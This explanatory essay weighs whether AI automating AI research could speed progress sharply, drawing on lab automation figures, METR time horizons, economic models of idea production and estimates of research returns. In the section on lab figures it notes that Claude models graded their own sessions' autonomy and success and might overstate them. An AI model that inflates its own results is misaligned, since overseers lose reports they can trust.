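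Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that the world's computers could perform about 10<sup>21</sup>, as many as 1,000 to 100,000 brains. On those figures, computing is still very scarce. Another estimate he cites is that capacity might reach 10<sup>54</sup> in the long run, and ten billion brains would then make up less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total. These numbers are extremely speculative, and an AI system may need much more or much less computing than a brain does, but the conclusion requires only that computing eventually far outgrows the human population.

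Workers could still earn a good living if wages became a tiny share of a huge total income. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI if labour and computing were the only scarce resources. Workers could always form a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them at least that much as a group. Individual workers could still end up much worse off. The proof also fails if machines compete with people for something else that is scarce, such as land. By contrast, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) models machines as perfect substitutes for workers, with both using the same stock of ordinary capital. In that model, the value of each worker's labour falls as companies add machines.

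If computing is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, people who do the last unautomated essential tasks earn a premium, because everyone needs those tasks done and machines can't do them. Their wages drop suddenly when an AI system learns the final task. Rising pay for expert researchers would therefore be weak evidence that they will stay necessary.

All of this depends on Restrepo's assumption that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops the assumption for physical work. If even one essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of computing, people stay necessary. That would protect human work in general, but it might not affect a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would need little physical work.

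*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is a more relevant reply, because it concerns a task that research cannot skip. It identifies human verification as the bottleneck to growth and concludes that people "will indeed be missed", since they must decide what to aim for, check what the machines produce and accept liability for it. Checking is a large part of research, but some checking, such as running tests on code, is among the easiest work to automate. Liability keeps a person involved because the law requires someone to answer for mistakes, whether or not that person is better at finding them.

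### When customers want a person

Some customers want a person to serve them, even when a machine would do the job equally well. Computers have played better chess than any human since the late 1990s, but spectators still follow human champions, and the best players earn a living from the game. If buyers care about who does the work, a machine cannot supply quite the same thing, however much computing power it has.

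Restrepo doubts that this preference would hold for every kind of work. He imagines an AI system that works as well as the best therapists, is available at any hour and knows the patient perfectly, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He also doubts that parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. He is probably right about diagnosis, where the patient wants a result. He is less convincing about therapy, and the argument barely applies to a wedding singer or a priest. His ceiling on wages would disappear for such work, because there would be no machine substitute whose cost could set it. As owners of computing grew richer, they might pay more for human company, and people could keep both jobs and good wages.

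The preference for human work does not protect AI researchers in the same way. A laboratory wants discoveries, and a training method that halves the cost of a model is equally valuable whether a person or a machine found it. A government could require people to do or approve the research, which might slow an explosion. But that would depend on the government choosing to impose the rule, and it would affect only the laboratories that obeyed.

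### People and machines as a team

People might also remain necessary because a person working with a machine does better than the machine alone. Chess has the clearest record of how long such an advantage can last. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted chess in which players consult a computer, and the first such match took place in 1998. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. They won because they were good at choosing which positions to investigate and which program to trust.

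As chess programs kept improving, the human contribution shrank. In a similar tournament in 2017, a program playing alone finished first. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days to consult computers about a move, nearly every game now ends in a draw, so it's hard to tell whether the person adds anything. Teams of people and programs therefore kept an edge for roughly ten to twenty years after a machine first beat the world champion. A similar delay in AI research would be very important, but there is no reason to expect it to last as long. The edge lasts until machines can do what the person was contributing, and machines that helped to improve themselves might reach that point sooner.

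Chess teams were also unusually good at combining their abilities. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The combination did worse at decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, than at creating text or images, though only about a tenth of the measurements involved creative work.

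A person who works with a better machine has to know when to overrule it, and people who are worse at the task are often worse at judging that too. Later experiments with language models found the same problem. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who couldn't scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Bean and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to almost 1,300 members of the public. Language models that received the full description named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time. Users left out important symptoms, partly because the models didn't prompt for them, and this accounted for part of the gap.

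None of these experiments tested expert AI researchers, who know the weaknesses of their systems better than most doctors do. But the results suggest that human involvement can slow or weaken work that the machine already does better than the person. Researchers are most likely to remain useful in the parts of the work they still do better than the machine. How much those parts would limit a laboratory depends on the tasks that make up AI research.

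### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology. Radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, up 48 per cent in ten years. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

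AI learned to read many kinds of image well. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), an AI system read chest X-rays more accurately than most of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to decide whether each scan needed one human reader or two. The readers' workload fell by 44 per cent, and they found at least as many cancers as readers working without AI.

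Radiologists kept their jobs and high pay partly because reading images takes up less than half of their time. They spend the rest talking to other doctors and to patients, supervising scans and teaching. Many AI systems detect only one or two conditions and do worse on images from an unfamiliar hospital. Regulators and insurers also usually require a doctor to make the final decision. Faster readings encourage doctors to order more scans, much as people bought more cloth when it became cheaper.

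Some of these reasons could apply to AI research, which also includes tasks that current systems do badly, but others couldn't. A company that uses AI to improve its own software doesn't need a licensed professional to sign each experiment, and a failed experiment usually harms no patient. Extra demand wouldn't preserve the need for human researchers either. A hospital that orders more scans needs more radiologists only because a person still has to read or approve them, whereas a laboratory that wanted more research could run more copies of any system able to do the work.

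## How much AI research is already automated

AI systems now do much of the work that used to fill an AI researcher's day, while surgeons still operate and most trucks still have drivers. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asking when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. The respondents put AI researchers last, decades after surgeons. They may still be right about the job as a whole, because its least automated parts, such as choosing a worthwhile question, could take a long time to automate.

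### From writing code to choosing questions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts AI research into six kinds of work: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them. In January 2026, the company's researchers used AI agents, systems that carry out many steps without a person directing each one, mostly to write code. By August they used agents more for all six kinds of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring running experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the text agents produced, though this somewhat understates how much planning they did, because a plan is much shorter than the program that follows from it.

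Writing code is the most automated stage. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Merged code is code accepted into the shared codebase, so the figure excludes drafts that engineers threw away. Many but not all of the company's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own.

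Agents have also taken over much of the work of running and debugging experiments. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, a task that Anthropic says would normally take two or three days. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for stuck colleagues. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, OpenAI's leading model, can't solve some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

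The best AI systems can outperform people at experiments once someone has set the goal and a way to score the results. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so it doesn't mean Anthropic now trains its real models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

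Agents can also design experiments, at least for some problems. Anthropic had a group of them study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

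It is harder to test whether systems can interpret results and decide what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. But these moments were selected because the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The models are improving at this, but the test doesn't show that they have better judgement than the researchers.

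People still choose the research questions. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and Anthropic says people keep an advantage in choosing problems "for now". Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems are sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. This is useful, but choosing among ideas that people have already proposed is much easier than finding an idea worth testing.

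### What the laboratories' overall figures count

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude completes autonomously, with people supervising only at a high level. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. It is much lower than the share of code Claude writes because an engineer who plans a change, has Claude write it and corrects the result has automated the coding but not the rest of the work.

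Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overstate the autonomy of work done by another copy of itself, and a newer model might apply the categories differently from an older one. The company's success rates have the same weakness, because a Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

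OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based this claim on its own measurements, which show that over the previous six months people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so agents finished fewer than half of all tasks of this length without help.

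The same announcement reports that agents at OpenAI now run for 3.1 working days for every day a research staff member works. This ratio measures running time rather than results, so an agent that spends a whole night on an approach that fails still adds more than a day to the total.

Both companies have a commercial interest in appearing far ahead, but they have also published facts that make their claims less impressive, including the failures at moments when people had chosen well and the frequent interventions. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that when OpenAI described this acceleration, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also warned of growing dangers and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

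The staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them are weaker evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up and many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

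### Time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is based on tests of AI systems rather than people's impressions of their own productivity. METR gives the systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and hires programmers to find out how long the same tasks take people. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes a programmer about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Systems usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a curve to each system's results to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon.

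GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-5 (2025) had one of about three hours. According to Anthropic's account of the later results, Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. The horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four.

The measurement no longer works for the most capable systems. METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours and said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. To find the length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the system fails. It has few tasks that take people several days, so once a system succeeds at most of the longest ones, the estimate depends on a handful of results and on assumptions about untested tasks. A horizon of 20 hours and one of 100 could then look much the same. New long tasks are also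 expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each.

A system with a 16-hour horizon has only an even chance of completing a 16-hour task, so a company can't leave it alone for two working days and expect a good result. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row and one failure ruined it, the project would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. In practice a person or another agent can catch some failures and try again, which is one reason interventions remain so common. The tasks in the set also have clear instructions and a definite test of success, which research often lacks.

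### Two attempts at original research

Other researchers have submitted AI-written papers to academic conferences for anonymous review. In 2025, a system called the AI Scientist wrote three papers for a workshop at a leading conference, and one scored well enough to be accepted. Such a success is hard to interpret, partly because reviewers often disagree. When the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, they found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successful ones.

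Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a more demanding test. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. The first question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resembles its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, and access to chips for experiments. A co-author of the corresponding human paper then graded each agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

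The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier research, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, and later gave them an extra day and asked for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded from their failure that no such signal could work.

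The agents' first ideas were good and resembled those the human authors had started with, but the agents gave up on them too soon, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit for AI models unspent. They could also consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents responded by qualifying their claims instead of changing the research.

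This last failure might be easy to fix. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, a company could train agents to produce work the reviewers approve of, much as it already trains them to write code that passes tests. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their experiment can't show whether this would work, because both papers were bad. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but it might have rejected good papers too.

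Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same question and helped write the study. These limitations don't seem enough to explain such low scores, and a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using different agent software, produced similar failures. Newer models have appeared since. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors they couldn't resolve, so even specialists had underestimated what the systems could do.

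Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. If that is right, agents that never write a good conference paper could still do most of the work of improving AI.

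### Why easy gains can mislead

In many of the cases where agents do best, they start with something that nobody has yet tried very hard to improve. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this makes agents look more capable than they are. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple but finds them slowly. An agent finds apples quickly but can reach only the low ones. If *λ* is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then

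*share of apples left = λe<sup>−(h + a)</sup> + (1 − λ)e<sup>−h</sup>*

where *h* and *a* are the amounts of searching by people and by agents, adjusted for how quickly each finds apples. The agent's effort, *a*, appears only in the first term, because however long it searches, it can't pick a high apple.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 40 of them hanging low. Each month a person picks 10 per cent of all the remaining apples, while an agent picks 80 per cent of the remaining low ones. The table shows how many apples each would have picked by the end of each month, working alone on identical trees.

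| Month | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 10 |
| 2 | 38 | 19 |
| 3 | 40 | 27 |
| 4 | 40 | 34 |
| 5 | 40 | 41 |

A measurement of only the first month would show the agent doing the work of more than three people, but by the fifth month the person has overtaken it. A person who works on the tree after the agent has a head start of a little under five months, the time they would have needed to pick 40 apples alone. The head start happens only once, and a second agent with the same reach would add almost nothing.

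Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a professional could in between a week and a month. They call this a very loose reading of the evidence. Part of that evidence comes from a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which entrants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 since May 2024. One human invention, a new method of adjusting the model's internal numbers during training, reduced the time by 21 per cent, and large AI companies have since adopted it. Two improvements credited to AI systems saved about 1 per cent each. Kirgis and colleagues list more recent work reporting that agents beat a human baseline in the same competition, so the agents' abilities have already grown.

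The model is also a reason to read Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up cautiously, since code that can be made 52 times faster must have had many easy improvements left. The same agent would gain far less from code that experts had spent years improving.

In reality, the supply of improvements that agents can find doesn't stay fixed. New AI models arrive every few months and can find harder ones, and a human discovery often creates new easy ones. Agents also make people faster, which this account leaves out. Progress could therefore look smooth even if each AI model soon ran out of improvements it could find. The next section covers whether each generation of models extends the next one's abilities enough to sustain an acceleration.

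### Whether AI progress has sped up

If AI were already making AI research much faster, AI systems should be improving faster too. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons began to grow about 40 per cent faster that October. The timing suggests that agents caused neither change, because Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code until 2025. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more training by trial and error.

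Since then the index has risen steadily, by about 14 or 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. During that time agents went from helping with code to writing most of it, but the index's rate of increase hardly changed.

Anthropic found a jump in growth in the spring of 2026, when it calculated its own version of the trend with Mythos Preview included. If the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, the growth rate had nearly doubled. If it began with Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, the rate had more than quadrupled. Because the estimate depends so much on the starting point, it provides little evidence about the long-run trend.

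Steady progress doesn't prove that agents have made no difference, because improvements get harder to find and progress might have slowed without them. The laboratories have also been using more and more compute, which could hide a slowdown or account for growth that people credit to agents. The models released by September 2026 also reflect months of earlier work, some of it done before agents took on so much of the research.

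The index is too imprecise to detect a modest acceleration. A 30 per cent speed-up in research would have added about two points to the best score over six months, but Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, is nearly seven points wide.

Anthropic's own assessment is compatible with a modest effect. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in its August risk report, the company said AI had made its AI research significantly faster but did not yet believe the pace had doubled. OpenAI says that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but that the overall pace probably won't increase as much as its figures for code and experiments. The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI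 reports that agents' success rate on its researchers' requests generally rose between January and July, but some of that improvement may come from the researchers, who choose what to ask for and learn which requests work.

### How eight times the code can mean much less progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If a researcher used to spend three hours of a ten-hour day writing code, and agents now make that part eight times faster, the coding takes about 22 minutes. The other work still takes seven hours, so the researcher finishes the day's work about 1.36 times as fast. At Anthropic, code review has already become a bottleneck, because people struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

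Much of the extra code is also worth less than the code people used to write, because companies asked for only the most valuable programs when engineers' time was expensive. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful but not necessarily worth four years of an engineer's salary, since Anthropic had not thought them worth that when people would have had to make them. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by a writer at Redwood Research, gives similar reasons for doubting the company's estimates of its productivity. An earlier Redwood Research post included a guess that engineers might not even double their productivity if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code.

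Even a real gain in researchers' productivity would speed up AI progress by less, because progress also depends on experiments, which need compute. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but the company also had far more compute, so agents can't account for all of the increase.

Nobody has measured how much faster AI would improve if researchers worked faster with the same chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. The Redwood Research writer thinks about fivefold would be enough if each researcher really worked that much faster. This disagreement greatly affects how to interpret the staff poll. Suppose each doubling of researchers' speed raises the pace of progress by the same percentage. If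 researchers really were four times faster, AI progress would be about 30 per cent faster on Anthropic's estimate and about 80 per cent faster on Redwood's.

Two METR researchers, in a note on its website, call the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the feedback loop and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues want governments to require figures that would narrow the uncertainty, including how laboratories divide their spending between human researchers, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

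## Whether better AI outruns the growing difficulty of AI research

Each new AI model can take on more of the work of AI research, but that work gets harder as researchers use up the easier improvements. AI progress can speed itself up only if the models' contribution grows faster than the difficulty. Economists have measured this kind of difficulty in many fields and have an equation for comparing it with the growth of research effort.

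### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with progress in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated the effective number of researchers in a field by dividing its research spending by researchers' wages. The chip figure mentioned earlier comes from this paper. The research effort needed to keep the number of transistors doubling about every two years grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has not sped up.

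Ideas got harder to find both in chipmaking and in the whole economy, but at very different rates. Research effort on chips rose eighteenfold over 43 years, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled 21 or 22 times. Each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors. In the whole economy, each doubling of effort went with only about a third of a doubling in productivity.

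If every doubling of the transistors on a chip had also doubled the number of chip researchers, the industry would have had far more researchers than it needed to keep up its pace, and progress would have accelerated despite the growing difficulty. But chip researchers are people, and a better chip doesn't produce more of them. When AI does the research, the researchers are software, so better software could mean more researchers.

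### Jones's equation

Jones published the standard equation for the growth of ideas in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is

*dA/dt = δ L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>*

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, *dA/dt* is how fast it improves, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect it to be lower, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's results and spend time coordinating. If *λ* is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.68 times as fast.

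The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to *L<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>*. If *β* is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent, so the next doubling takes 1.41 times as long.

The growth rate stays constant if research labour grows just fast enough for *L<sup>λ</sup>* to keep up with *A<sup>β</sup>*. Efficiency then doubles *λ/β* times each time research labour doubles. This ratio is called the *returns to research effort*, or *r*. Bloom and colleagues' figures give an *r* of about 5 for chips and about a third for the American economy.

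With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever *β* is above zero, however large *r* is. Jones argued that technology kept growing exponentially because it also allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers. Toby Ord's paper for Forethought cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the world's population grew faster as it became larger. That feedback loop depended on people raising more children as they became more productive, which takes much longer than copying software. It broke down in the twentieth century as birth rates fell.

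### When the researchers are software

Suppose AI systems can do all of AI research as well as people. The amount of research labour is then the compute that runs these systems, *C*, multiplied by how much research each unit of compute yields, *A*. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, for example, can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, although Chan and colleagues think the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. They assume that expert-level systems would need no more compute to run than present ones. If better software halved the compute needed for each day of research, the same chips could run twice as many researchers.

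Replacing *L* with *C* × *A* in Jones's equation gives

*dA/dt = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>*

If compute is fixed, the percentage growth rate of efficiency is now proportional to *A<sup>λ−β</sup>*. It rises as the software improves if *λ* is greater than *β*, or equivalently if *r* is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. The table compares two cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

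| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| Time for ten doublings | 5.2 years | 13.9 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 2 months | 24 months |

Ideas get harder at the same rate in both cases, which differ only in how much the laboratory gains from running more AI researchers at once. The earlier disagreement about whether a thousand copies of one talented researcher would share her blind spots is therefore a disagreement about *λ*, whose value could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

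The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates but not how sharply. If *λ* were 0.3 and *β* were 0.2, *r* would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.84. Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is 1.25 in the first column of the table and 0.9 in the second. Both versions of *r* equal 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but their other values aren't interchangeable.

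Ord notes that this model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour more than in intelligence, since its AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He regards it as a kind of lower bound, because a laboratory could also use its research to make the systems more intelligent, and would presumably do some of both.

The lower bound holds only if extra AI researchers add to the research effort, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test based on the public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers cost more at first, roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, but they kept finding improvements. If the agents had been equivalent to human researchers, buying more of their time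 would have kept producing improvements too. The model may still describe future systems, but current ones don't satisfy its main assumption.

### Estimates of r for software

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compare this method with more sophisticated ones and apply them to several kinds of software. For the chess program Stockfish, they measured efficiency by how much less computing it needed over the years to play equally well, and they estimate that *r* is about 0.83. At that value, progress would have slowed if chess programs had been able to write better chess programs and their number had depended only on their own efficiency.

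Other estimates are higher. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill gave central estimates of these returns between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Their 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals extend below 1, so the data for those subfields are compatible with progress that fades.

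These studies provide less evidence than the same number of independent studies would, because some of them share sources and authors. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), say that their paper and the one by Eth and Davidson both draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Besiroglu also co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, and Anson Ho co-wrote both that paper and the one with Whitfill.

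The most basic problem is deciding whose work to count. Suppose the efficiency of some kind of software doubles every year. If the number of specialists working on it also doubles every year, *r* is 1. If a researcher instead counts everyone in the wider field, whose numbers double every two years, *r* is 2. Erdil and colleagues point out that specialist groups often grow faster than the wider field when a subject is new, because they start from a small base. Counting only specialists also misses outsiders' contributions. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks, a technique that owed a great deal to research outside chess. Bloom and colleagues dropped many possible cases, such as the falling price of light, because they couldn't identify all the research that had contributed.

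Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. This method leaves out anyone who didn't publish and counts a part-time contributor the same as a full-time one. They warn that the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are shakier than most people realise.

Researchers often can't tell from the statistics which measure of effort is right. Erdil and colleagues compared Jones's equation with a version in which research effort has no effect, to test whether effort helps explain the path of progress. They report that, in practice, including effort may not improve the fit significantly, whichever measure is used. More researchers surely make some difference, but such data can't show how much, so estimates of *r* based on them depend heavily on the assumptions behind them.

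Chan and colleagues discuss several reasons why *r* in an automated laboratory might differ from these historical estimates. It could be lower because the compute used in AI grew rapidly over the period the data cover. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in the estimates may therefore have required more chips, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would get less from the same ideas.

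Returns could also be higher than the estimates suggest. Most of the data cover only the main training run, not the improvements companies make afterwards, such as further training or better tools for the model to use. A modest gain in capability could also add more to research than the equation predicts, if no number of mediocre researchers can do what one genius does.

The estimates of *r* for AI also measure a different kind of efficiency from the one in the theory. They measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently it runs finished models. More efficient training gives a laboratory a better model for the same compute, not more copies of the model. Chan and colleagues assume that the better model is worth proportionately more researchers, but they acknowledge that this is questionable.

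The estimates make it more likely than not that *r* for AI software is above 1, but the evidence is too weak to rely on. The estimates also come from a period when people did the research. Economists have tested equations like Jones's on growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether the equations would hold if the research workforce became thousands of times larger.

### From an estimate of r to a tenfold pace

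Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how soon AI progress would be ten times as fast as today if AI research were fully automated and nothing else slowed it.

They average the estimates for the three subfields, which gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. Progress becomes ten times as fast after log<sub>2</sub>(10) ÷ 0.39 doublings, or about 8.5, which they round up to nine.

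For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double the efficiency of training. The later doublings take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2.0 months and so on, down to about two weeks for the ninth. Adding up all nine gives

*4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months*

By then the software would be about 500 times as efficient, and progress that takes a year today would take about five weeks. If efficiency instead kept doubling every 4.5 months, the 500-fold improvement would take more than three years.

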